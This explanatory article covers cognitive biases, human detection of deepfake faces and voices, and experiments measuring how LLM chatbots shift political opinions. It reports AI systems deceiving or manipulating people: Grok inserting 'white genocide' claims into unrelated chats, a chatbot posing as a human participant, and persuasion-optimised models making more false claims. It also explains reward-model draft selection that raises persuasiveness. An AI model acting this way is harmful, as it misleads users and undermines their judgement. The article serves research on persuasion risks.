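# How people's biases make generative AI dangerous: persuasion, propaganda and misplaced trust

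## Background: persuasion, mental shortcuts and the misuse of machines

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio or video on request. Much of the harm it can do depends on ordinary errors of human judgement. People can use it to deceive others. For example, a government agency might fill a rival country's social media with invented commentators, or a fraudster might copy a manager's voice to get a payment approved. People can also cause harm without ill will by trusting the software when it is wrong, as when a doctor accepts a program's faulty reading of a scan.

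Both can happen at once. In May 2025 Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*). Whoever controls a popular assistant can reach people who already rely on it for other things.

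### Mental shortcuts

In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) described how people estimate probabilities using heuristics, mental shortcuts that replace a hard question with an easier one. They compared this to judging distance by eye, where people take an object to be nearer the sharper it looks. The rule has some validity because more distant objects in any one scene do look blurrier, but people overestimate distances in haze and underestimate them on very clear days. Such errors, called cognitive biases, are systematic, so anyone who knows the shortcut can predict them and can also try to cause them.

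The representativeness heuristic means judging how likely something is by how well it fits a stereotype. In one experiment, people read short personality sketches and estimated the chance that each described an engineer rather than a lawyer. Half of them believed the sketches came from a pool of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and the other half believed it was 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. Under Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the odds that a sketch describes an engineer are the odds in the pool multiplied by a factor for how much better the sketch fits an engineer than a lawyer. That factor is the same for both groups, so the first group's odds should be (70/30) ÷ (30/70), or about 5.4 times, the second's. But the two groups gave nearly the same answers. People who saw no sketch used the proportions correctly, while those who read a sketch written to contain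 no useful information ignored the proportions and put the chance at 50%.

The other two heuristics in *Judgment under Uncertainty* are availability (judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind) and anchoring (starting a numerical estimate from whatever figure is at hand). The shortcuts that matter most for persuasion are assumptions about people: that experts are usually right, that a widely shared view is probably sound, and that the person in charge should be obeyed.

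Psychologists disagree about how harmful mental shortcuts are. Gerd Gigerenzer has argued that under uncertainty simple rules learned from experience often beat long analysis, and Tversky and Kahneman themselves called heuristics "quite useful". A shortcut works as long as the cue accompanies the thing it stands for. Generative AI can produce the cue alone, such as a professional's vocabulary without a professional or many agreeing accounts without a crowd of people behind them.

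### Two routes to persuasion

Research on persuasion arrived at a similar picture after years of conflicting results. By the 1970s, some experiments had found that an expert speaker wins more agreement, others that expertise makes no difference, and a few that it reduces agreement. Petty and Cacioppo (1986) tried to reconcile these results in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*. By "elaboration" they mean thinking about the arguments in a message. Their model has two routes to persuasion, a central route on which people weigh the arguments and a peripheral route on which they rely on a cue, such as who is speaking.

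Their example is a finance minister's plan to reform taxes. One citizen takes the central route by recalculating her own tax bill under the new rules, consulting a lawyer and listing the pros and cons. Another takes the peripheral route and backs the plan because he thinks the minister knows the subject. Most people fall somewhere between the two. How carefully they evaluate the plan depends on their motivation, such as whether it affects them, and on their ability, so even someone who cares a great deal may rely on cues when the material is too technical.

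*Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, 1981) tested the idea on 145 students at the University of Missouri. They all heard a recording calling for a compulsory final exam in each student's main subject. The researchers varied three things: whether the exam would start next year or in ten years, whether the arguments were strong (statistics and data) or weak (anecdotes and opinion), and whether the text supposedly came from a commission chaired by a Princeton professor or from a high-school class. In the standardised scores below, zero is the average for all participants, and higher scores are more favourable to the exam.

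| | Strong arguments, professor | Strong arguments, school class | Weak arguments, professor | Weak arguments, school class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam next year | 0.64 | 0.61 | −0.38 | −0.58 |
| Exam in ten years | 0.40 | −0.12 | 0.25 | −0.64 |

Students who would have to sit the exam responded to the arguments and hardly at all to the source, while those who would have left long before it was introduced responded mainly to the source.

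The result looks more modest when compared with a further 18 students who heard no recording and averaged −0.18. Only the two groups that heard strong arguments about an exam next year scored reliably higher than they did, and no group scored reliably lower. Some of the gap between professor and school class may have come from students reacting against the school class, but the groups, with about 18 students each, were too small to establish that, or to show that the professor's name alone persuaded anyone. Students also inferred the author's expertise from the quality of the arguments, which is relevant to machine-written text. Strong arguments raised their rating of the author's qualifications from 4.9 to 7.6 on an 11-point scale, while the professor's name raised it from 5.7 to 6.8.

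Chaiken (1980) had found a similar pattern using the likability of the speaker and the number of arguments. Petty and colleagues objected that the number of arguments can also work as a cue, because a listener can notice that there are many without thinking about any of them. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* that chatbots change opinions most when they pack a conversation with factual claims. The same objection is relevant here, because it is hard to tell whether the people they persuade have weighed the claims or only noticed how many there were.

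The central route does not guarantee a sound conclusion either, because people can think hard in a biased way, looking for reasons to keep the opinion they started with. But Petty and Cacioppo expected opinions formed by weighing arguments to last longer, resist counter-argument better and predict behaviour better than opinions formed from cues.

### Persuasion, manipulation and propaganda

Persuasion, in the broad sense, is changing what someone believes or does through communication. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024), El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, distinguish it from coercion by requiring that the person could in principle resist. They describe two kinds of persuasive AI output, both likely to shape, reinforce or change people's beliefs, preferences or behaviour. Rationally persuasive output does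 this by giving people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulative output exploits biases and heuristics or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. Deception, which instils false beliefs, is one kind of manipulation, but playing on someone's guilt can also be manipulative, even if every statement is true.

Philosophers disagree about where rational persuasion ends and manipulation begins. On one influential account, manipulation must be intentional and hidden, but Michael Klenk has offered counterexamples in which it happens openly. El-Sayed and colleagues' definition requires neither condition, so it suits software whose intentions are unclear. Philosophers also disagree about appeals to emotion, since fear of a real danger can be a good reason to act. Most actual persuasion combines rational and manipulative methods.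 El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites sound evidence on exercise and also shames clients about their bodies.

Persuasion by the peripheral route is not always manipulation. When a doctor mentions her profession, the cue is also honest evidence that she knows the subject. The same statement from a chatbot posing as a doctor is manipulation. Even persuasion by good reasons can end badly. For example, someone may persuade a parent to serve a child a nutritious meal without knowing about the child's allergy.

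Propaganda has no single agreed definition, but the word usually means organised persuasion of a public on behalf of a government, party or cause. It may be true or false, open or covert. Researchers call it an influence operation when the organisers hide who is behind it.

### What a large language model adds

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a vast amount of text to predict what comes next. It writes a reply piece by piece, each time choosing a likely continuation of the text so far. This training makes replies fluent more reliably than it makes them true, because a false sentence can be just as likely a continuation as a true one.

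There are two main ways to steer such a model. Prompting means giving it instructions in ordinary language, and the company that runs a chatbot can add standing instructions that users never see. Post-training means training the model further after it has learned to predict text, which changes how it behaves in general. Hackenburg and colleagues used both. Their simplest prompt told the model only to be as persuasive as it could. They also tried two post-training methods. The first, training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, brought no reliable gain. In the second, another model trained to predict changes of opinion scored at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring one. This raised the persuasive effect of a small, freely available model by about half, to the level of a version of GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's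 leading models at the time. Small models of this kind can run on a laptop, where the safeguards that large developers build into their own products don't apply.

Before LLMs, someone had to spend time writing persuasive text. Posters and leaflets were cheap per reader but could not reply, so replying to people meant paying canvassers by the hour. An LLM can hold thousands of conversations at once. In the 2025 experiments, GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in dialogue than through its own 200-word message, and the figure for the later GPT-4.5 was 52%. El-Sayed and colleagues add that a chatbot can adjust its approach to each reply, that it can persuade someone over a long acquaintance in steps too small to notice, and that humans could review only a small fraction of the exchanges.

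### How researchers measure persuasion

Most of these figures come from one kind of experiment. In Hackenburg and colleagues' version, British adults rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100. The researchers randomly assigned some of them to talk with an LLM that argued for a set position, while a control group had no persuasive conversation. Afterwards everyone rated the statements again. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, in percentage points (pp). If the first group averages 58 and the control group 50, the effect is 8 pp. The control group is needed because people's answers also shift for other reasons, including being asked twice.

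An average shift of 8 percentage points could mean that everyone moved a little or that a few people moved a lot. Relative figures can also make an effect seem larger than it is. For example, the 41% advantage of dialogue over a written message was a difference of 2.9 percentage points.

Researchers also use pp for the share of people who do something, and the two uses are easy to confuse. Velez and colleagues had participants hold a single, openly persuasive conversation about universal basic income, a regular state payment to everyone. The conversation moved opinion by 0.49 points on a five-point scale, equivalent to about 12 points on a scale of 0 to 100. They then treated one question as a ballot, counting "support" as a yes and every other answer, including neutral, as a no. By that count, the conversation shifted 21 pp of the votes, because a small move from neutral to support counts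 as a whole vote.

The setting matters at least as much as the unit. People in a survey experiment are paid to sit through the argument. When the same researchers instead had a chatbot work its arguments into participants' everyday use over eight weeks, the shift on the ballot measure was 1 percentage point, and the margin of error included zero.

Changes in opinion are also a poor guide to changes in behaviour. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, counted signatures on real petitions and found that a conversation with an LLM raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. Across versions of the chatbot, the correlation between how much they changed opinions and how many signatures they gathered was close to zero. This fits poorly with Petty and Cacioppo's expectation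 that well-argued opinions carry over into behaviour. One likely reason is that opinions changed mostly among people who did not yet support the petition, while signing rose mostly among those who already did.

### Misuse, disuse and abuse

Researchers were studying the mistakes people make with machines before generative AI existed, starting with autopilots, alarms and factory controls. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley introduced terms for these mistakes that researchers still use.

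- **Misuse** is over-reliance: people stop checking the machine, or let its output bias their decisions. In 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground after its navigation system failed and the crew did not notice. Heavy workload makes misuse more likely, as does a display that does not make plain what the machine is doing.
- **Disuse** is neglect of a machine that would have helped. False alarms are a common cause.
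- **Abuse** is the fault of designers and managers, who automate a task without regard for what this does to human performance and leave the operator with whatever is left over. It can lead to both misuse and disuse.

The false-alarm problem involves the same mistake as the engineers and lawyers example, which is ignoring base rates. Suppose a monitor catches every real fault and sounds wrongly in only 1% of normal cases. If one case in 1,000 is a real fault, then 1,000 cases produce one true alarm and about ten false ones. Designers who forget how rare faults are will build such a monitor and think it accurate. Staff will learn to ignore its alarms, and this will seem justified until a real fault occurs.

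It is less confusing to call Parasuraman and Riley's "misuse" over-trust and their "disuse" under-trust, because in AI policy "misuse" usually means malicious use by a fraudster, a propagandist or a hostile state. Both senses of "misuse" matter for generative AI, and they match the two kinds of harm described at the outset.

Research on AI advice has since made these ideas easier to measure. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, what a person does; someone may distrust a system and have to use it anyway. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice. Both have to be judged case by case, because a person who accepts every answer from a system that is right nine times in ten will score well overall, perhaps better than a colleague who checks, while repeating all of the system's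 errors.

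## Perception: telling synthetic faces, voices and videos from real ones

A deepfake is an image, recording or video that AI has made or altered to show something that did not happen. Researchers also use the word for photorealistic faces of people who do not exist. Often the only safeguard against a deepfake is the judgment of the person looking or listening. Experiments show that people are poor at telling deepfakes from real media, and poor at judging how well they do it.

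### Why human senses make poor detectors

Early synthetic faces often had visible flaws, such as distorted teeth, glasses that merged into the face, ears that were not quite attached and backgrounds that bled into the hair (Gilbert, 2026, *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds*). The best current generators rarely make these mistakes, but people who learned to look for them may still feel sure they can spot a fake. The review *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content* reports that viewers were better at detecting the output of older generators, and that no single gaze pattern distinguished synthetic faces from real ones.

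People's expectations about voices can also be out of date. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) asked people which features they had relied on when judging whether faces and voices were real. Those who relied on inflection, the emphasis and emotion in speech, were more likely to judge a voice human but no more likely to be right. This may be because listeners still expect synthetic speech to sound flat, as it used to. Attention to breathing was weakly associated with better accuracy on voices, and attention to smooth skin was weakly associated with better accuracy on faces.

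Synthetic faces also tend to be close to the average face. Psychologists describe faces as points in a "face-space", with typical, familiar-looking faces clustered near the centre and distinctive ones further out. A generator learns from thousands of photographs and does best near the centre, where it has the most examples. *AI Hyperrealism* (Miller et al., 2023) found that people judged White synthetic faces to be human more often than they did photographs of White people, and attributed this to the synthetic faces' averageness.

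Later work has weakened that explanation. *Face Averageness as a Predictor of Perceived Realism and Trustworthiness* (Ivory and Nightingale, 2026) compared the positions of 478 points on each of 1,200 faces. The synthetic faces were slightly closer to the average than the real ones, but people misjudged the most average synthetic faces no more often than the other synthetic faces.

People also assume that what they see and hear is genuine unless something makes them suspicious. The psychologist Timothy Levine calls this the truth-default. It is a heuristic like those Tversky and Kahneman described, and it works well as long as most faces and voices belong to real people.

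### Sensitivity and criterion

An accuracy score combines how well people can tell fakes from real items with how readily they call something fake. In a test where half the items are fake, someone who always answers "real" scores 50%, and someone who tosses a coin gets the same score on average. Signal detection theory provides separate measures of people's ability to tell the difference and their readiness to answer "fake".

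The theory assumes that every item gives the viewer an impression of how fake it is. Fakes seem more fake on average, but impressions vary, so a plot of them shows two overlapping bell curves, one for real items and one for fakes. The viewer sets a cut-off and calls everything above it fake. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the distance of the cut-off from the midpoint between the centres.

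To calculate them, researchers need the hit rate H, which is the share of fakes that people call fake, and the false-alarm rate F, which is the share of real items that people call fake:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means people are guessing, and a d′ of 1 with a neutral cut-off gives 69% accuracy. A positive c means people lean towards "real", and a negative c means they lean towards "fake".

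Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Is this real?*, showed 2,203 students 200 faces each, half of them photographs and half generated by StyleGAN2, an older Nvidia model. The students judged 31% of the synthetic faces fake, and 33% of the real ones. Their sensitivity (d′) was −0.06, meaning they could not tell the two apart, and their response bias (c) was 0.47, a clear leaning towards "real". Their 67% accuracy on the real faces would look like moderate skill if reported without their results on the synthetic ones.

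### How often people are right

*Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) pooled results from 56 papers with 86,155 participants. Average accuracy was 55.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 48.9% to 62.1%, so participants may have done no better than chance overall. Accuracy averaged 62% for audio, 57% for video, 53% for images and 52% for text, but the audio figure comes from only eight results and has a confidence interval of 38% to 83%.

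Such averages combine very different experiments. Somoray, Miller and Holmes (2025) reviewed 40 studies in *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection* but did not pool their results because the designs and measures of success varied too much.

The evidence is a little firmer for faces alone. *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026) combined 36 studies with 13,197 participants and found an accuracy of 56.1%, which is reliably better than chance but still means that people misjudged more than four faces in ten. They did better on real faces than on fake ones, as the truth-default would predict. Results varied a good deal here too.

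Help raises these figures somewhat. In experiments on improving detection, accuracy averaged 62% in Stockner and colleagues' analysis and 65% in Diel and colleagues', where the help included feedback and support from AI. But some training only makes people more suspicious of everything, which changes c but not d′.

People who are exceptionally good at recognising faces are slightly better than others at telling synthetic faces from real ones. *Too good to be true* (Dunn, White and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 such people, known as super-recognisers, and 89 motivated volunteers. Each judged 200 faces, half of them synthetic, after the researchers had removed any with obvious flaws. The super-recognisers got 57.3% right and the volunteers 50.7%, according to Dolan's *Why most people fail to spot AI-generated faces* (2026). Super-recognisers tended to call very average faces synthetic, while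 the volunteers went by apparent age and often wrongly took older-looking faces for real. Ivory and Nightingale found that averageness made no difference to accuracy, and suggest that super-recognisers may be responding to some other cue that they mistake for averageness.

Ivory and colleagues had the same 172 young adults judge both faces and voices, which allows a direct comparison. The faces were photographs of real people and images from Adobe Firefly, a newer generator than StyleGAN2. The voices were recordings of real speakers and clones made from such recordings with ElevenLabs, a commercial tool. Participants saw each face for 2.75 seconds and heard each voice once. They judged 65.5% of the faces and 54.0% of the voices correctly, with a d′ of 0.85 for faces and 0.20 for voices. In both tasks they leaned towards "real", more strongly for faces (c = 0.24) than for voices (c = 0.07).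 The signs of c are reversed from the original to match the formulas above.

How well participants judged faces barely predicted how well they judged voices. But people who felt sure about faces also felt sure about voices, even though they were close to guessing on voices. Participants had some sense of when they were right about a face. For voices, confidence was at best weakly related to accuracy, and on one measure the relationship was slightly negative.

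### Listening to voices in 2021 and 2026

Nicolas Müller has run the same online game twice, five years apart. Players can replay a clip as often as they like before deciding whether it is real, and the website then tells them the answer. *Human Perception of Audio Deepfakes* (Müller, Pizzi and Williams, 2021) covered 472 players and fakes from 13 systems. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) covered 1,768 players, 35,532 judgements and fakes from 138 systems.

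Players' accuracy on fake voices barely fell, from 72.9% to 71.2%, but their accuracy on real voices fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. The false-alarm rate, the share of real voices they called fake, therefore rose from 27.3% to 35.9%.

| | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate, H | 0.729 | 0.712 |
| False-alarm rate, F | 0.273 | 0.359 |
| z(H) | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| z(F) | −0.60 | −0.36 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.21 | 0.92 |
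| Criterion, c | 0.00 | −0.10 |

Müller and Choong conclude that people have become more sceptical of all speech but no worse at hearing the marks of synthesis. The calculation supports only the first claim. If the players' sensitivity had stayed at 1.21 and only their suspicion had grown, they would have caught about 80% of fakes by the time they were rejecting 35.9% of real voices. They caught 71%, so their sensitivity fell too. With a neutral criterion, that fall would have reduced accuracy to about 68% on both real and fake voices. It accounts for roughly five of the 8.6 percentage points lost on real voices, and the extra suspicion accounts for the rest.

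The steady figure for fakes also hides a difference between systems. Players caught 76.8% of the fakes from one newer family of systems, known as flow-matching, but only 61.3% of those from commercial services, which anyone can use. (Müller also works for one such company, Resemble AI.)

The change may not reflect a general loss of trust. The real clips in 2026 came from different collections of recordings, and people may have found them odder. The 2021 analysis excluded anyone who had played fewer than ten rounds, while the 2026 analysis excluded only those who had played fewer than five. This matters because players improve with practice, from 67% in their first five rounds to 71% among those who had played more than 15. Playing the game may also make people more suspicious. In an earlier experiment that Ivory and colleagues describe, listeners found real voices less real when they heard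 them alongside good clones than alongside cruder synthetic speech. The section on distrust discusses whether people doubt genuine recordings in daily life, and what harm that does.

### People against detection software

Whether software detects fakes better than people do depends heavily on the material. On the faces that the students had failed to tell apart, Pehlivanoglu and colleagues found one program 97% accurate and another 79%. They then showed 1,901 other students 70 ten-second videos of people talking, half of them deepfakes. The students were 63% accurate, and the better of two programs was 49% accurate. That program caught 83% of the fakes, but only because it called nearly everything fake, including 86% of the real videos.

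The researchers had chosen programs that had not been trained on that collection of videos, so the result shows how well the software performs on unfamiliar material rather than its best performance. The deepfakes also came from a collection published in 2020, and people might do worse with newer ones.

In a larger comparison, people also outperformed detection programs. Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian (2026), in *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos*, tested 200 people and 95 programs. On YouTube videos, people averaged 74.3% and programs 61.0%. On footage that volunteers had shot at home, mostly on phones, people averaged 78.4% and programs 53.7%. The deepfakes in the home footage were face swaps made with publicly available tools, so people may not do as well on video that a generator makes from scratch.

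People also tended to err by accepting fakes, while programs tended to err by rejecting real videos. When the researchers combined many judgements from both, accuracy on the YouTube videos rose to 94.1%. On the home footage, adding the programs did not help, because people's pooled judgements were already 92.8% accurate. Pooling cancels out individual errors, so it needs people who can perceive at least some difference between real and fake. When Dunn and colleagues pooled answers about synthetic faces, groups of eight super-recognisers improved, but the volunteers, who had been guessing, did not.

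For voices, Müller and Choong's program was right 94.5% of the time, against 68.7% for people. Such high scores need scrutiny, though, because a simple program in the 2021 study reached 95% partly because silence in the recordings revealed which were fake. After Müller and colleagues trimmed the silence, a more advanced program did about as well as the players. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes another evaluation in which people recognised genuine speech more often than several programs did.

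### Outside the laboratory

Most experiments alert participants at the start that they may encounter fakes. People scrolling through social media or answering the phone are thinking about what someone has said and what to do about it, and may never consider that it could be fake. Ivory and colleagues therefore suspect that the leaning towards "real" is stronger in daily life than in their results, and that people catch fewer fakes.

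In other ways, fakes are harder to spot in experiments than in everyday life. Researchers often remove the clumsiest fakes, and the voice game plays the most convincing systems more often than the rest. Test clips also come without a sender or a history, whereas someone who gets a strange call from a relative can hang up and ring back. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) similarly criticises most voice tests for using short, neutral sentences, and its experiment places human and synthetic voices in scam scripts instead. The subject of a clip can also affect judgements, which varied in one study of college students when the material had political overtones.

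Then there is the share of fakes, which is about half in the experiments with faces, voices and videos described above. Suppose instead that one recording in 100 is fake and that listeners do as well as the players of 2026. Out of 1,000 recordings they would flag seven of the ten fakes, along with 355 of the 990 real ones, so about 98% of their alarms would be false. They would make far fewer mistakes by believing everything. In the terms of signal detection theory, the criterion that produces the fewest errors is

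c = ln[(1 − p) ÷ p] ÷ d′

where p is the share of fakes. With a p of 0.01 and a d′ of 0.92, c comes to about 5, a cut-off so high that practically no fake would reach it. The truth-default is therefore a sensible policy for someone whose only aim is to be right as often as possible. It is a bad one when a single mistake is very expensive, as when a fraudster with a cloned voice asks for a bank transfer.

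## Conversation: how chatbots change opinions and actions

Recognizing a chatbot does little to protect people from its arguments. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, had an LLM argue about immigration with two groups of people. It told one group it was an AI and posed as a fellow participant with the other. It was equally persuasive with both groups.

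### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The most detailed evidence comes from three experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues published in *Science* in December 2025. The participants, 76,977 British adults, discussed political issues from a list of 707 with one of 19 LLMs. Each person explained their view in writing, then exchanged two to ten rounds of messages with the model. Participants could leave after two rounds and still get paid, but conversations averaged seven rounds and nine minutes. The researchers randomly assigned each person's model, its training, its instructions and whether it had any information about the person. This let them estimate how much each factor added to the persuasive effect, which averaged 9.4 percentage points.

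| Change | Added effect (pp) |
|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 (GPT-4o), 3.6 (GPT-4.5) |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Reward model added to freely available LLMs | 2.3 |
| Reward model added to leading companies' LLMs | 0.6 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, instead of only "be persuasive" | 2.3 |
| Ten times more computation in training | 1.6 |
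| Personal information about the user | 0.4 |

Larger models were more persuasive, but later training (post-training) could matter more than size. The two versions of GPT-4o differ in their post-training but are probably the same size. The newer one was more persuasive than the older one, and than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which are probably much larger. Among the leading companies' models, size was not reliably linked to persuasiveness, possibly because each company trains its models differently.

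The reward model in the table is the program, described in the background section, that picks the best of the chatbot's 12 or 20 draft replies at each turn. Hackenburg and colleagues trained it on 56,283 conversations for which they knew how far the person's opinion had moved. It was trained to predict that final change from a partial conversation. The chatbot was not trained on these predictions, so all of the gain came from choosing among its drafts.

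Picking the best draft only helps if the drafts differ. If their scores follow a bell curve, the best of 12 drafts averages about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 20 about 1.9, so making the drafts more varied helps more than adding similar ones. The leading companies' models tend to give more consistent replies, which Hackenburg and colleagues suspect is why the method did so little for them.

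Personal information made the least difference. Many people have worried about microtargeting, which means fitting a message to each recipient's traits. The researchers tried three ways of doing this, and none added as much as one percentage point. The simplest was to put the person's starting opinion and their reasons for it in the chatbot's instructions. The other two also used facts such as age, party and trust in AI, either to train the chatbot or to score its drafts. These results may understate the value of tailoring, because a chatbot given no personal information can still respond to what the person says.

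A single message offers no such opportunity, and tailoring it did not clearly help either. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, assigned 3,681 Americans to one of four treatments or a control group. GPT-4 wrote one group a generic message, wrote another a message tailored to their background and views, argued with a third for six turns, and held a "motivational interview" with the fourth, asking questions so that people might find their own reasons to change. The treatments moved opinions on immigration and school teaching by roughly 2.5 to 4 percentage points, except that the interview had no clear effect on immigration. The experiments were large enough to detect differences of about two points between treatments, but not a gain as small as the 0.4 points in the table.

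Argyle and colleagues expected conversation to persuade better than a message, because replying makes people think about the arguments, which Petty and Cacioppo call the central route to persuasion. They found no such advantage, but Hackenburg and colleagues found a clear one. The results may differ because Argyle and colleagues' conversations were short and their treatments all made much the same core arguments. A nine-minute conversation can include far more facts than a 200-word message. If so, the advantage of conversation may come more from the amount of information it delivers than from the exchange itself.

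### Counting the claims

Hackenburg and colleagues measured this as information density, the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation. They used GPT-4o to find 466,769 claims in about 91,000 conversations. They then used a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. Professional fact-checkers checked a sample of 198 messages, and their counts and ratings agreed well with the software's.

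The researchers had given the chatbots one of eight sets of instructions. Instructions to use facts and evidence produced the most claims and the largest effect, 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for telling the model only to be as persuasive as it could. Two methods that human campaigners use, appealing to the listener's own moral values and drawing out the listener's views at length before arguing, did worse than that basic instruction. Across the eight sets, each extra claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38).

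The researchers also used a statistical model to pick out the 500 conversations whose set-up promised the largest effect. These moved opinions by 15.9 points, against the average of 9.4, and by 26.5 points among people who had disagreed at the start. They contained 22.1 claims each, against an average of 5.6. At 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims predict an additional

(22.1 − 5.6) × 0.30 ≈ 5.0 percentage points,

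which is about three-quarters of the 6.5-point gap. Using the ends of the interval instead gives anything from 3.8 to 6.3 points.

Hackenburg and colleagues randomised the instructions, not the claims, so this does not show that adding a claim to a conversation makes it 0.30 points more persuasive. A chatbot that has to supply evidence may also write longer messages or sound more expert. The correlation between the number of claims and persuasion was 0.76, but it was estimated from only eight sets of instructions, and its 95% interval ran from 0.05 to 0.99. The data are therefore consistent with anything from almost no correlation to a nearly perfect one. The 0.30 figure has a narrower interval, but it is the slope of a line, which can depend heavily on one extreme point. Here that point may be the instruction to use facts.

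### Are false claims more persuasive?

Chatbots that made more claims also made more errors. The fact-checking software rated 81% of all claims as accurate, meaning that they scored above 50 out of 100. In the 500 conversations with the most persuasive set-ups, 29.7% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% in the average conversation. That is about 6.6 false claims per conversation instead of 0.9. Accurate claims also rose, from about 4.7 to 15.5, so roughly a third of the additional claims were false.

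The falsehoods may have helped persuade people, since an invented statistic can be as striking as the argument requires. Or they may have been a by-product of demanding so many facts. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when its instructions called for facts, and 78% of the time otherwise.

Most of the evidence supports the by-product explanation. Across the set-ups, conversations with more false claims were no more persuasive once the researchers took the total number of claims into account. Models trained to imitate successful conversations made more accurate claims and were no less persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues also told one model to make up information, and this did not make it more persuasive. But that test was weak, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

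The by-product explanation is not very reassuring, because false claims seem to persuade about as well as true ones. In later experiments, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people whether their conversation partner had lied or made things up. The answers were almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). Someone who selects chatbots purely for persuasiveness may therefore get more falsehoods without asking for any, and the audience is unlikely to object. The section on deception covers chatbots that promote false beliefs on purpose.

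### Chatbots against skilled people

The same 2026 experiments compared AI with human persuaders, all working by text. The humans included members of the public, the top tenth of entrants in a persuasion tournament, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. Professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm took part in a separate experiment. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

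| Persuader | Effect on opinion (pp) |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top entrants in the tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and length | about 9.7 |
| AI without limits | 13.9 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. They made about 54% more claims afterwards, but their persuasiveness did not reliably improve.

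Slowing the AI down and shortening its replies was more effective. It normally wrote 294 words per reply and sent them almost at once, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. Participants also rated its arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less.

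This test comes closer to varying the amount of information directly. The limits cut the number of claims per conversation from about 37 to 12 and reduced the persuasive effect by 4.2 points, or about 0.17 points per claim removed. That is little more than half the earlier figure, even though the limits also removed any advantage the AI got from quick replies. Later claims may add less than earlier ones, or the earlier figure may have included the effects of other things. The researchers could not say why more claims persuade. Each claim may add a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include one that matters to a particular person. Some people may also take the length of the list as a sign of a strong case, which would be the peripheral route again.

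### Chatbots against campaign advertisements

Advertising is a more realistic comparison than champion debaters, because political campaigns do not send a debater to each voter. In Chen and colleagues' 2025 experiments, Claude 3.5 and 3.7 were about as persuasive as videos of people making the same case. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) repeated the comparison with 19,145 participants and seven models released in 2025. It measured the share of people who took the chatbot's side afterwards, so its figures are not comparable with changes on a scale of 0 to 100.

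Chatbots raised support by 20.3 percentage points for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. A campaign advertisement raised it by 13.5 points. Chatbots also raised opposition to a higher minimum wage by 13.6 points. The advertisement for that issue failed to play, so the researchers estimated its effect at 5.9 points by taking a result from the 2025 experiments and adjusting it for differences between the participants. Claude models were generally the most persuasive and Grok the least.

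Chen, Kalla and Le copied the instruction to use facts from the *Science* experiments, but it did not make the chatbots more persuasive overall. The improvements for Claude and Grok were small enough to be chance, while GPT models became less persuasive. With GPT-5, the effect fell from 20.4 to 11.0 points. The researchers also had an LLM rate how prominent various methods were in each conversation. Suggesting something to do, such as calling a state representative, had the strongest association with changes of opinion, while citing sources and numbers had no clear association.

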